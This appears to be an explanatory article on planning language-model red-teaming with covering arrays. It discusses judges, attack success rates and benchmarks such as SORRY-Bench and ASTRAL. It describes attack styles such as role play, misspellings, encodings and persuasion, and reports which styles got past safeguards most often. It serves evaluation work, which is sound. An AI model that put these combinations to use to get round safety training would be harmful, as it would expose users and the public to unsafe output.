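# Combinatorial interaction testing of language models across prompt attributes

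## Prompt attributes, red-teaming and covering arrays

Combinatorial interaction testing is a method for testing software whose behaviour depends on many settings. Trying every combination of settings is usually impractical, so the tester runs a much smaller set of tests that still includes every combination of values for any two settings, any three, or whatever number the tester picks. Engineers have used the method on compilers, telephone switches and web applications.

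Prompts to a language model also vary in many ways at once, including their topic, their language, who the writer claims to be (a nurse or a student, for example), and the format they ask for, such as a letter or a list. Each of these dimensions is an attribute, and each setting of an attribute, such as French for language, is a value. A tester can therefore plan a set of prompts much as an engineer plans a set of software configurations. Red-teaming is the obvious place to try this, because there are a huge number of possible prompts and failures are often rare.

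### Red-teaming, judges and attack success rates

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, often using inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that it is often done in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. The idea came from cyber-security, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI red-teaming still inherits most of its concepts from that field. The practice has become routine, and the EU's AI Act and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic treat it as a key part of evaluating a model.

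In the common form of red-teaming, a tester sends the model an adversarial prompt and checks whether the reply is harmful. An adversarial prompt is a request the model should refuse, usually with some disguise or pressure added. A harmful reply counts as a successful attack or, equivalently, a model failure.

A judge decides whether a reply is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes a prompt and the reply to it, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge can be a person, a crude text search that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or a general language model with instructions on what to look for. At scale, it is mostly a general language model, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula,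 Licini and colleagues, 2026).

The attack success rate is then the share of adversarial prompts whose replies the judge marks as unsafe. This rate is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the judge.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. The reviewers then ran eight judges from those papers on the same 1,040 replies from two small Llama models, under an attack that appends a machine-generated string of characters to the request. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The first author labelled the same replies by hand and got 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

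All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and 918 of those were replies they all called harmless. The 112 disputed replies contained 39 of the 48 that the human labeller counted as harmful. When failures are rare, a judge can be right about nearly all replies and still be wrong about most of the harmful ones. The older model appeared more vulnerable than the newer one under one judge (4.4% against 1.9%) and less vulnerable under another (3.5% against 7.7%), though only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

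Some of this is plain error. One moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some of it is disagreement about what counts as a failure. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. The model has more or less complied, but the joke will harm nobody, so whether this is a failure depends on whether the tester cares about compliance or consequences. A judge may apply either criterion without the tester having chosen it. Defining failure in the judge's instructions may not help much. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when the safety definition they were given differed from the one they had learned in training.

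Evidence on the reliability of automated judges is mixed. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) compared verdicts on 100 prompts and replies. Two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, so it did about as well as a second person would have. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts are clear). The labellers saw only flagged replies, so this figure cannot show how many harmful ones the judge missed. One of the attacks also made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The result is still a warning for anyone who searches hard for failures and relies on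 an automated judge to count them.

A judge's errors can also distort tests built from attributes, because they may be more common on some kinds of prompt than on others. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one classifier missed 16 of the 26 replies from the newer Llama model that the human labeller counted as harmful, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation. A tester relying on that classifier would conclude that the model is fairly safe on misinformation, when in fact the classifier often fails to detect it. Judge errors could also create apparent differences between languages or formats.

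The attack success rate also depends on which prompts are tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails on 40% of prompts in one attack style and on 2% in each of nine others. A test set split equally among the ten styles gives a rate of 5.8%. If half the prompts use the first style, the rate is 21% for the same model and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity that changes with the mix of requests, the conditions of the attack and how the tester combines the results of repeated tries. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and both rates are valid measures of them. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

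### An example with five attributes

Suppose a team wants to red-team a model and decides to vary five things about its prompts.

| Attribute | Number of values | Some of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | 10 | fraud and scams, self-harm, cybercrime and hacking |
| Attack style | 10 | role play, misspellings, authority manipulation |
| Persona | 6 | student, nurse, journalist |
| Language | 8 | English, French, Swahili |
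| Format | 5 | question, letter, list |

The risk category is the kind of harm the prompt asks for. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) lists ten suitable categories, which include terrorism, illegal weapons, controlled substances and incitement to discrimination besides those in the table. The attack style is how the prompt asks for it, such as by setting up a fictional scene, garbling the spelling or appealing to a claimed authority. Samvelyan and colleagues also used a grid of ten categories by ten styles in their automated search for adversarial prompts. The persona is who the prompt's writer claims to be, and the format is the form of answer the prompt requests. The personas, languages and formats are illustrative, and another team would pick others.

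Choosing one value from each attribute defines a kind of prompt, such as a request about fraud, framed as role play, from a supposed student, in French, for a letter. The full grid has 10 × 10 × 6 × 8 × 5 = 24,000 cells. Each cell needs a prompt, an answer from the model, and a judge to read that answer. At a minute per answer, a human judge would need 400 hours to read them all. Each new attribute multiplies the size of the grid, so a sixth attribute with four values would bring it to 96,000 cells.

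### What a covering array guarantees

Most of those 24,000 cells partly repeat others. For example, 300 of them combine French with role play and differ only in risk category, persona and format. If that combination triggers a weakness in the model regardless of the other attributes, testing one of the 300 could be enough to reveal it.

French as the language and role play as the attack style form a 2-way combination, or pair. A t-way combination fixes the values of t attributes. The five-attribute example has only 598 pairs, and each prompt contains ten of them, one for each way of choosing two attributes out of five. So a small set of well-chosen prompts can cover every pair.

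A covering array is a table of tests, with one row per test and one column per attribute, in which every allowed t-way combination of attribute values appears in at least one row. Combinations that make no sense are not allowed, and a good array leaves them out. The number t is the array's strength. An array of strength 1 includes every value at least once, while one of strength 2 includes every allowed pair of values from different attributes, which testers call pairwise testing. When t equals the number of attributes, the array is the full grid.

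The smallest example worth looking at has four attributes with three values each. The full grid has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. These nine rows are a covering array of strength 2:

| Row | Attack style | Persona | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | role play | student | English | question |
| 2 | role play | nurse | French | letter |
| 3 | role play | journalist | Swahili | list |
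| 4 | misspellings | student | French | list |
| 5 | misspellings | nurse | Swahili | question |
| 6 | misspellings | journalist | English | letter |
| 7 | authority manipulation | student | Swahili | letter |
| 8 | authority manipulation | nurse | English | list |
| 9 | authority manipulation | journalist | French | question |

The language and format columns, for example, have nine possible pairs of values, and each pair occurs in one row. English occurs with a question in row 1, a letter in row 6 and a list in row 8. French occurs with the same three formats in rows 9, 2 and 4, and Swahili in rows 5, 7 and 3. The other five pairs of columns work the same way, so the nine rows cover all 54 pairs.

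Not every set of nine tests covers all 54 pairs. A more familiar plan also takes nine tests here, a standard prompt and eight variations that each change one attribute. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997), in *The AETG System*, calculated the coverage of this plan for telephone calls rather than the prompts in the table above. The standard test contains six pairs, and each variation adds three more by pairing the changed value with the three standard values that remain. The plan therefore covers 6 + 8 × 3 = 30 of the 54 pairs and misses every pair of two non-standard values.

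The guarantee covers only combinations up to the chosen strength. The nine-row table pairs role play with English (row 1), role play with a letter (row 2) and English with a letter (row 6), but no row has all three together. It contains 36 of the 108 possible 3-way combinations. A model that fails only on English role-play prompts asking for a letter would pass all nine tests. To be sure of testing every such combination, the tester needs an array of strength 3, which has at least 27 rows because any three of these attributes have 27 combinations. By the same reasoning, a pairwise array for the five-attribute example needs at least 100 prompts, one for each pairing of risk category and attack style.

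### From field trials to software

The method comes from designed experiments, which R. A. Fisher and others developed in the 1920s to improve farm yields. An experimenter who varies soil treatment, seed and watering at the same time wants a plan that separates their effects. One such plan is the orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of values appears the same number of times. The nine rows above happen to form one, with each pair appearing exactly once.

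Software testers borrowed these tables in the 1980s. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, trace the first papers to Robert Mandl in 1985, who was testing compilers, and Keizo Tatsumi in 1987. Tatsumi saw that software tests don't need the balance that experiments require, because each combination just needs to appear at least once. He also saw that the plan must leave out impossible combinations, such as a browser on an operating system that cannot run it. Changing an orthogonal array in these two ways gives a covering array. NIST's page of covering-array tables includes a small example for four attributes with two values each, which we can call "on" and "off". Five tests cover every pair of values for any two attributes. One test has all four attributes off, and each of the other four turns off a different attribute and leaves the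 remaining three on. The array is unbalanced because, for any two attributes, both are on in two tests, while each of the other three combinations appears once.

Dropping the balance requirement greatly reduces the number of tests when there are many attributes. For 100 attributes with two values each, an orthogonal array needs at least 101 tests and a covering array needs 10. Those figures come from Cohen and colleagues, who built the AETG system in the 1990s at Bellcore, a telephone research company, to generate covering arrays automatically. In one application, to software that handles calls to 800 numbers, pairwise testing cut the 336 valid scenarios in their test model to 30. Each scenario took a few hours to run. They justified the method by claiming that a few settings acting together cause many of the troublesome faults. They admitted that it is easy to construct a fault that only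 one exact combination triggers, and they asked for more study of how common such faults are.

NIST took up that study, and its researchers' analyses of real failure reports suggested that testing pairs of settings would not always be enough. Testing combinations of three or more settings was rare at the time. In *Automated Combinatorial Test Methods*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2008) attributed this to a lack of good algorithms, the larger number of tests, and the work of determining the correct result for each one. They introduced tools that cover combinations of up to six settings. This work produced ACTS, a free array generator.

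All of this experience concerns ordinary programs, where a fault often sits in code that runs only under particular settings. A language model has no code written specifically for role play in French, so it is an open question whether its failures depend on combinations of attributes at all. A model might be weaker in Swahili than in English by about the same amount whatever the attack style, and a tester could then find the weakness by trying each language in turn, without a covering array. If combinations do matter, it is also an open question whether a set of prompts that covers them finds more failures than the same number of prompts chosen at random or by a search program that favors whatever has worked so far.

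## How many factors trigger a software failure

A pairwise array can miss a failure that occurs only when three settings are combined, so its usefulness depends on how many settings it takes to trigger real failures. Researchers at NIST began counting these settings from failure reports in 1999.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) brought together the early counts of how many conditions must hold at once for a failure to happen, and added a new count. Each condition, such as a setting having a particular value, is a factor. In their example, a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. This failure has two factors, and the two values are its failure-triggering combination, the smallest set of values that causes it.

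### Counting factors in failure reports

The medical figures come from recalls of devices such as insulin pumps and cardiac monitors between 1983 and 1997. Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, identified the type of software fault in 342 recalls, but only 109 records had enough detail for them to count the factors. Many of the others listed the cause only as "software error". One ventilator could fail when two factors combined: an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two factors. The most complex needed four: a dose given on demand, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery.

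Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, did the same for two open-source programs. They read 194 reports of critical bugs in the Mozilla web browser, all since fixed, and 171 reports on the Apache web server. The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. These came from development and integration testing, before the system's release.

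*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) lists these results alongside figures for network security software from K. Z. Bell's 2006 dissertation. The table gives the share of failures triggered by at most the stated number of factors.

| System | Material | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
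| Web browser | 194 bug reports | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 171 bug reports | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 329 error reports | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | released network protocols | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

One or two factors were enough to trigger 62% to 97% of failures, depending on the system. Two-factor failures account for 25 to 47 percentage points of that. The step from one factor to two matters most for choosing a test plan, because one-factor failures don't require a covering array. Based on these figures, pairs are well worth covering, and so are triples in three of the five systems.

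Much less data supports the limit of six. Only the browser and the server had six-factor failures, with roughly one report (0.6%) for the browser and six (3.6%) for the server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also classified a larger sample of one kind of failure, 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. One factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, two were enough for 99%, and none needed more than three.

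### Why a few factors are usually enough

Ordinary programs decide what to do by testing conditions, and a fault does no harm until the program reaches the faulty instructions. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), illustrates this with the ventilator. In simplified form, the code might be:

```
if altitude_setting == 0:
    if flow_volume < 2.2:
        run the faulty instructions
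```

A test with an altitude of 0 and a flow of 1 exposes the fault whatever the other settings are, as long as they do not divert the program before it reaches the faulty code. One row of a covering array can therefore stand in for all the combinations that contain the same pair.

If most conditions in programs involve few variables, most failures should need few factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei counted the variables in 7,685 branching conditions from the software of five airborne systems. Of these conditions, 74.1% had only one variable, 93.7% had at most two and 98.2% had at most three, although one had 19. The number of factors behind failures in the NASA database has almost the same distribution. Failures in the browser, server and network software needed more factors than the branch counts would predict.

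Nested conditions are one likely reason. Each condition in the ventilator example tests a single variable, but the program reaches the fault only when both conditions are met, so the failure involves two factors.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest another reason: testing and use remove the easy failures first, leaving those that need more factors. Kuhn's 2012 slides order the five systems by number of users, from tens of testers for the NASA database to hundreds of millions of people for network protocols. The share of one-factor failures falls in the same order, from 68% to 17%. This could be chance, since there are only five systems and the user numbers are very rough. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues compared released products with software still in development and found no sign that release made the remaining failures more complex. The medical devices were already on the market, yet their failures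 needed fewer factors than those of the browser and server, which were still in development.

### Objections and replies

The counts cover only failures that somebody found and reported. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions may never occur during testing, or may occur only once, so that nobody can say what caused it. Kuhn and Reilly noted that the reports didn't record how much testing had taken place, and that users may have been finding the easier bugs. In the medical sample, 233 of the 342 recalls had too little detail for anyone to count the factors involved. If complex failures are harder to describe, they are probably more common among those 233 than among the recalls that were counted.

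Counting factors from a bug report also takes some guesswork. The server reports often listed a whole configuration when perhaps only one or two settings mattered, which would make the count too high. The count can also be too low, because a report that lists one function as the cause counts as one factor, even if that function sets several other conditions that together cause the failure.

A more practical difficulty is that a tester has to list the factors beforehand, whereas the researchers counted them after the failure, when they already knew which ones mattered. A pairwise array would catch the ventilator fault only if the tester had included both altitude and flow, and had chosen an altitude of 0 and some flow below 2.2. Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the browser reports was unique to one report, so a tester would have needed a very long list of factors to include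 them all. The 76% for the browser is therefore the share of reported failures that pairwise testing could have found with the right factors and values, and a real test plan would probably find fewer.

*Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006) objects to the technique's reputation. Bach says that combinatorial testing is one of his favourite things, so his complaint is about the hype around pairwise coverage. The paper advises testers to "develop skill, take ownership, but do not trust 'Best Practice'", a line Juvvala (2013) quotes in *Pitfalls Of Pairwise Testing*. "All pairs covered" is easy to misread, because it means only all pairs of the values the tester thought to list. It doesn't cover triples, and it doesn't help if the tester fails to notice a wrong result.

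DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007) gives an example of the misreading. A tester had spent a long time building a pairwise table for a project that was already a year late, and a senior manager told him it would impress the auditors. He then realised that he had not yet used the product. When he did, he found so many serious problems that the pairwise tests would have been a waste of time. A commenter on the post defended pairwise tables as a low-effort way to start exploring how variables interact before running more targeted tests, but warned that testers often enter the chosen values and then don't run the program far enough to see their effect.

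The NIST researchers agree that testing pairs is not enough. In their 2010 guide, they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and they recommend covering combinations of four to six factors where failures would be serious. They have some evidence for this recommendation that does not rely on bug reports. In an earlier article, also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) describe tests of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 faulty versions of the module, mostly through small changes such as replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". Pairwise tests detected 53% of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five factors detected all of them.

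The faults were planted, so the study didn't depend on anyone having already found them, and the researchers actually ran the tests. The module has 12 inputs, and the reported number of values for each gives 460,800 possible combinations in total. Covering all combinations of up to six inputs took 17,000 tests, or under 4% of that total. However, a small module's inputs are easy to list, and planted faults may not resemble programmers' accidental ones.

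NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (updated in 2024) adds that, in multiple studies, covering four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. This evidence better addresses the worry about unreported failures, since exhaustive testing doesn't depend on what users notice, but the comparison is possible only for systems small enough to test completely. The same page calls the pattern of few-factor failures the "interaction rule" and cautions that the rule cannot guarantee that testing will find all defects.

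Results from pairwise tests on working software are mixed. Kuhn and Reilly cite tests of Remote Agent, a program that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all single values and pairs detected 88% of the bugs in finding correct plans, but only 50% of those in the interface to the planning engine. An article by Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and Justin Hunter, reprinted in LogiGear Magazine, reports a better result. In ten commercial projects, one team chose tests by hand while another used pairwise tests on the same application. The pairwise teams found every defect the others found, and in five projects they found more. Hunter, who ran the comparison, was also chief executive of Hexawise, which sells a tool for designing such tests.

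### Does the argument carry over to neural networks?

A neural network turns the whole prompt into numbers and computes a response through a long series of calculations, using weights learned in training. Every part of the prompt can affect the result, and there are no branches like the ventilator's. The branch counts from aircraft software are therefore no reason to expect that two or three attributes will decide whether a language model fails.

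Small effects could also add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model complies with a harmful request only when the prompt scores at least four points for pressure, and that five attributes each have one value that adds a point. No one, two or three of these values would cause a failure, but any four would. A pairwise array would include four of them in the same prompt only by luck. In a program, such a failure would need a condition that adds up several variables or a deep nest of branches, both of which are uncommon in the code that NIST examined, whereas neural networks normally compute by adding up many influences.

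The 2004 paper also states that covering all small combinations is close to exhaustive testing only if the variables have a small set of distinct values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. Prompts fit neither condition well. "Role play" is one value in a test plan, but it covers many different texts, and a model may refuse one and answer another. In software, a tester can often assume that values in the same class behave alike, because the code treats them alike. A model's response may also depend on the order of messages in a long conversation, which a single row of attribute values doesn't describe.

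The interaction rule might transfer to language models because it is an observation about failures. The explanation based on branch conditions came later and fits only some of the data. A network could follow a similar pattern for other reasons. For example, if safety training covered few examples in a certain language, the model might be weak in that language regardless of persona or format. Designed experiments were first used on crops, which have no branch conditions either. A deployed model may also sit behind filters written as ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks certain English words, and the branch explanation applies directly to those filters.

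Gradual effects may make failures easier to detect. The ventilator shows no sign of the failure when only one of its two conditions holds. A language model, however, fails on a given prompt with some probability, so a model that fails often when four values occur together may also fail occasionally when only two or three of them do. A pairwise test set could then detect the weakness, provided the tester runs enough prompts to notice a small rise in the failure rate.

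But the same probability weakens what a covering array guarantees. A program with a fault like the ventilator's fails every time the conditions hold, so one test per combination is enough. If a language model fails on 10% of tries with a particular pair of values, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten, even though the array covers that pair.

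## Describing prompts as attributes and values

As the ventilator example showed, a covering array guarantees nothing about factors the tester leaves out. For prompts, the input model is the list of attributes and their values, plus the rules about which values can go together.

The tester first chooses the attributes, divides each into values and states any constraints, which exclude combinations that make no sense or cannot be written. A program then generates an array in which each row is a list of values, such as "fraud, role play, student, French, letter". A person or another language model writes a prompt to match each row, and the tester checks that the prompt really has those values. A lot can go wrong in these last two steps, though they are usually trivial in ordinary software, where a browser's language is French once the tester has selected French.

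### Choosing attributes and values

Many testers start from someone else's list of categories. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compiled one of the most detailed for *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. They merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split vague ones such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes. GPT-4 then sorted the prompts from those datasets into the new categories. Four of the researchers read every prompt that fitted no category and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one, repeating the process until none of them wanted further changes. This gave 44 categories, with ten requests in each. The method is good at finding missing categories, but only for harms that already appear in some dataset.

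Prompts within a narrow category are more alike, so one of them represents the rest better, but narrow categories require a larger array. With 44 risk categories instead of 10, the earlier five-attribute example would need at least 440 prompts instead of 100 for pairwise coverage.

Xie and colleagues also varied the wording of the requests. They phrased all 440 as plain instructions and then rewrote each one in 20 ways, which added 8,800 prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a later paper that reuses the benchmark, lists most of these rewrites by type. Six of the 20 change the writing style, including one that turns the request into a question. Five add a persuasion technique such as citing an expert, four encode the text (in Morse code, for example) and five translate it.

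Each of these prompts has only one rewrite. As an input model, SORRY-Bench therefore has two attributes, the category with 44 values and the rewrite with 21 (the 20 rewrites and the plain instruction). The benchmark covers every pair of category and rewrite, but none of its prompts is both misspelled and in French, because those are values of the same attribute and a prompt can have only one of them. This suits Xie and colleagues, who wanted to isolate the effect of each rewrite. But if a language model fails only when two rewrites occur together, no covering array built on this input model will reveal the failure, whatever the array's strength.

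The five-attribute example has the same limitation, because its ten attack styles are values of one attribute. A tester could instead make each style a separate yes/no attribute, so that a prompt can have both role play and misspellings, either or neither. The full grid then grows from 24,000 cells to about 2.5 million, and the number of pairs from 598 to 1,068. But the minimum number of prompts for pairwise coverage falls from 100 to 80, because the largest set of pairs between two attributes was the 100 pairings of risk category and attack style, and is now the 80 pairings of risk category and language.

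However, a typical row may then combine about five of the ten styles. Such a prompt would be hard to write and unlike anything a user would send, and if the model failed, the tester would have to separate many possible causes. Few rows, if any, would test role play without other styles. The tester could add a constraint that allows at most two styles per prompt, or group the styles into two or three attributes so that each prompt takes one value from each group.

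Language models can help draft the input model. *Combinatorial test design model creation using large language models*, a paper from IBM Research, describes an initial trial in which a language model proposed attributes and values for common testing scenarios. The researchers then asked it for more use cases, which helped them find interactions and constraints. They found this useful for beginners who lack expertise in the system they are testing. The draft is only a starting point, and someone with that expertise still has to notice what is missing.

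### Stating constraints

Grouping the rewrites into separate attributes creates some impossible combinations. For example, one of SORRY-Bench's encodings is a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so it has no obvious form for Chinese characters. SORRY-Bench doesn't have this problem because no prompt has two rewrites, but a tester who makes encoding and language separate attributes would need a constraint to exclude the Caesar cipher with Chinese.

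Stating constraints before generating the array is better than deleting impossible rows afterwards. A row that pairs the Caesar cipher with Chinese might also contain the only test of Chinese with a nurse persona, so deleting the row would remove that test too. A generator given the constraint puts Chinese and the nurse persona together in another row.

Constraints can also exclude too much. A nurse who asks about weapons in heavy slang is an unlikely user, but someone trying to get round a model's safeguards has no reason to pose as a plausible user. If the tester excludes every odd combination, the array will miss any failures among them, and readers won't be able to tell this from the claim that it covers "all allowed pairs".

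A related choice is whether an attribute can be absent. In *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (2024), Perko, Nica and Wotawa built prompts from four components, each of which could be empty: an opening phrase about the symptoms, the kind of diagnosis wanted, a mention of the patient's age and gender, and an instruction about the style or length of the answer. There were 4 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 192 combinations, and 24 prompts covered every pair of values.

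They attached each of the 24 combinations to the same description of a woman with a firm, painless breast lump and fluid discharge, and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o. They counted how many of three diagnoses from a medically curated symptom checker appeared in each answer. Only one prompt produced an answer with all three. In the first row, all four components were empty, so the prompt contained only the symptom description, with no question. A constraint could have excluded that row, though patients may well write such messages.

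Perko and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. But one of their attributes, the number of diagnoses requested, also affected the scoring. The best prompt asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and the other three that asked for ten each scored two out of three. All four prompts that asked for the three most likely diagnoses scored one out of three. A list of ten diagnoses has more chances to include the right ones, so these scores could differ even if the model's medical judgement was the same for every prompt. Before adding an attribute, a tester should check that the same standard of success can apply to all its values.

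### ASTRAL

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed use of an input model for red-teaming. The tool writes unsafe prompts, sends them to a model and judges the replies. Its categories come from BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, and its styles and persuasion techniques come from SORRY-Bench.

| Attribute | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Safety category | 14 | child abuse, privacy violation, self-harm, terrorism and organised crime, and ten others |
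| Writing style | 6 | slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role play, misspellings, question |
| Persuasion technique | 5 | evidence, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, misrepresentation, logical appeal |

Style and persuasion are separate attributes, so a prompt can combine role play with an expert's endorsement, a combination that SORRY-Bench never uses. Role play and misspellings cannot occur together because both are values of the style attribute.

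Ugarte and colleagues propose choosing rows by combinatorial interaction testing, either pairwise or at a higher strength. The full grid in their experiment has only 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells, so they could run every cell, with three prompts each, for a total of 1,260 prompts. A pairwise array would have needed 84 rows, one for each pair of category and style, with the five techniques distributed so that each appears with every category and every style. With 15 prompts per row, that design would also have used 1,260 prompts. It would have tested each chosen combination more thoroughly but skipped 336 cells.

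GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts. For each row, it received the category, style and technique, with an instruction to mix the style and technique. It could also look up 20 example prompts for the category, all of which had already drawn unsafe replies from GPT-3.5. A second version of the tool added three examples of each style and technique, and a third added web search so that prompts could refer to recent news.

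GPT-3.5 also judged the replies, labelling each one safe, unsafe or unknown without being given the prompt. Ugarte and colleagues chose it after testing eight models on 353 safe and 353 unsafe replies, with 20 runs each. GPT-3.5 was correct 93% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4. It caught 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Llama Guard, a classifier designed for such work, missed 64% of the unsafe replies. But all 706 replies came from GPT-3.5, so its accuracy on other models' replies could differ.

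For comparison, the researchers drew 1,260 prompts at random from BeaverTails, 90 for each category. On five of the seven models, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts did. The best version found 22% more on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna. Across all seven models, the version with web search produced 1,126 replies that were judged unsafe, about 13% of its total.

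This does not show that covering combinations finds more failures. ASTRAL's generator worked from prompts that had already succeeded against one model, whereas the BeaverTails sample was random, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap. The comparison between versions is more informative about style. Adding the style and persuasion examples raised the number of failures from 267 to 368 on Mistral and from 216 to 271 on GPT-3.5, but slightly lowered it on three other models. These counts all come from the automated judge, and the researchers ran each set of prompts only once.

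Ugarte and colleagues then counted failures for each value separately. Role play was the most effective style on four of the seven models, or five with web search, and technical terms came next. The persuasion techniques differed little from one another. These totals cover one attribute at a time, so they do not show whether role play works especially well with a certain technique or category. Counts for pairs could have addressed this, since every pairing of a style and a technique had 42 prompts, but the paper does not give them.

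The experiments date from November 2024 and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for evaluating the method than for understanding current models.

### Later tests with ASTRAL

In January 2025, OpenAI gave Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues early access to its o3-mini model. For *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), they sent it 10,080 prompts, made up of the 3,780 from all three earlier versions and 6,300 new ones, with 15 for each cell. They read every reply the judge had labelled unsafe or unknown and confirmed 87 failures, or 0.9% of the prompts.

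OpenAI's system rejected about 45% of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the researchers counted these as safe. That is reasonable for a test of the whole system, but thousands of prompts counted as covering combinations probably never tested the model itself. The result might also change if OpenAI altered the filter.

The team also ran the 1,260 prompts from the web-search version on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 151 confirmed failures for DeepSeek (12%) and 15 for o3-mini (1.2%). Role play and technical terms were again the most effective styles. Slang and uncommon dialects made up a third of the prompts but accounted for only 12 of DeepSeek's failures.

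The manual checks show that a judge's reliability depends on the model it is judging. The researchers agreed with the judge on 148 of the 161 DeepSeek replies it labelled unsafe, but on only 79 of 122 in the larger o3-mini test. If nearly all replies are safe, even a low rate of false alarms produces a large share of the flagged cases. Nobody read the thousands of replies the judge labelled safe, so the number of failures it missed is unknown for both models.

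ASTRAL could run its full grid because it had only three attributes. *STELLAR* (2026) adds so many attributes that running the full grid is no longer practical. One method it tests is an array of strength 4.

### Synonyms and answer order as attributes

An attribute can describe a single word instead of the whole prompt. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel, Leithner and their co-authors treated each replaceable word in a question as an attribute, with its synonyms as the values. A question with four such words and three options for each fits the earlier nine-row table, so nine versions of the question cover every pair of word choices.

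They applied this method to yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, using two models, T5 and LLaMA. The method is attractive because it needs no new answer key. If the synonyms preserve a question's meaning, every variant has the same correct answer as the original. According to a summary by Perko and colleagues, accuracy was about the same on the variants as on the original questions.

Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because newly wrong answers can offset newly right ones. *KomMKonLLM*, a dataset from April 2025 that uses the same approach, therefore includes a measure of consistency, the share of variants that receive the same answer as the original. It has 27 questions, up to three synonyms for each replaced word, and results from six models.

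Testing a model by replacing words with synonyms assumes that the synonyms preserve meaning, which they may not. For example, a dictionary might offer "lesser" as a synonym for "minor", but the invented question "Can a minor sign a contract?" would make no sense with that replacement. A changed answer would then be evidence of a bad rewrite rather than an inconsistent model. The risk grows with the number of words replaced, because two synonyms that each work alone may not work together.

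Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), varied the order of the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders. A sequence covering array is a set of orders in which any three answers, for example, appear in every possible relative order, whether or not the fourth answer comes between them. Six orders are enough for four answers: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. Each contains four ordered triples, and together they contain all 24 possible triples exactly once.

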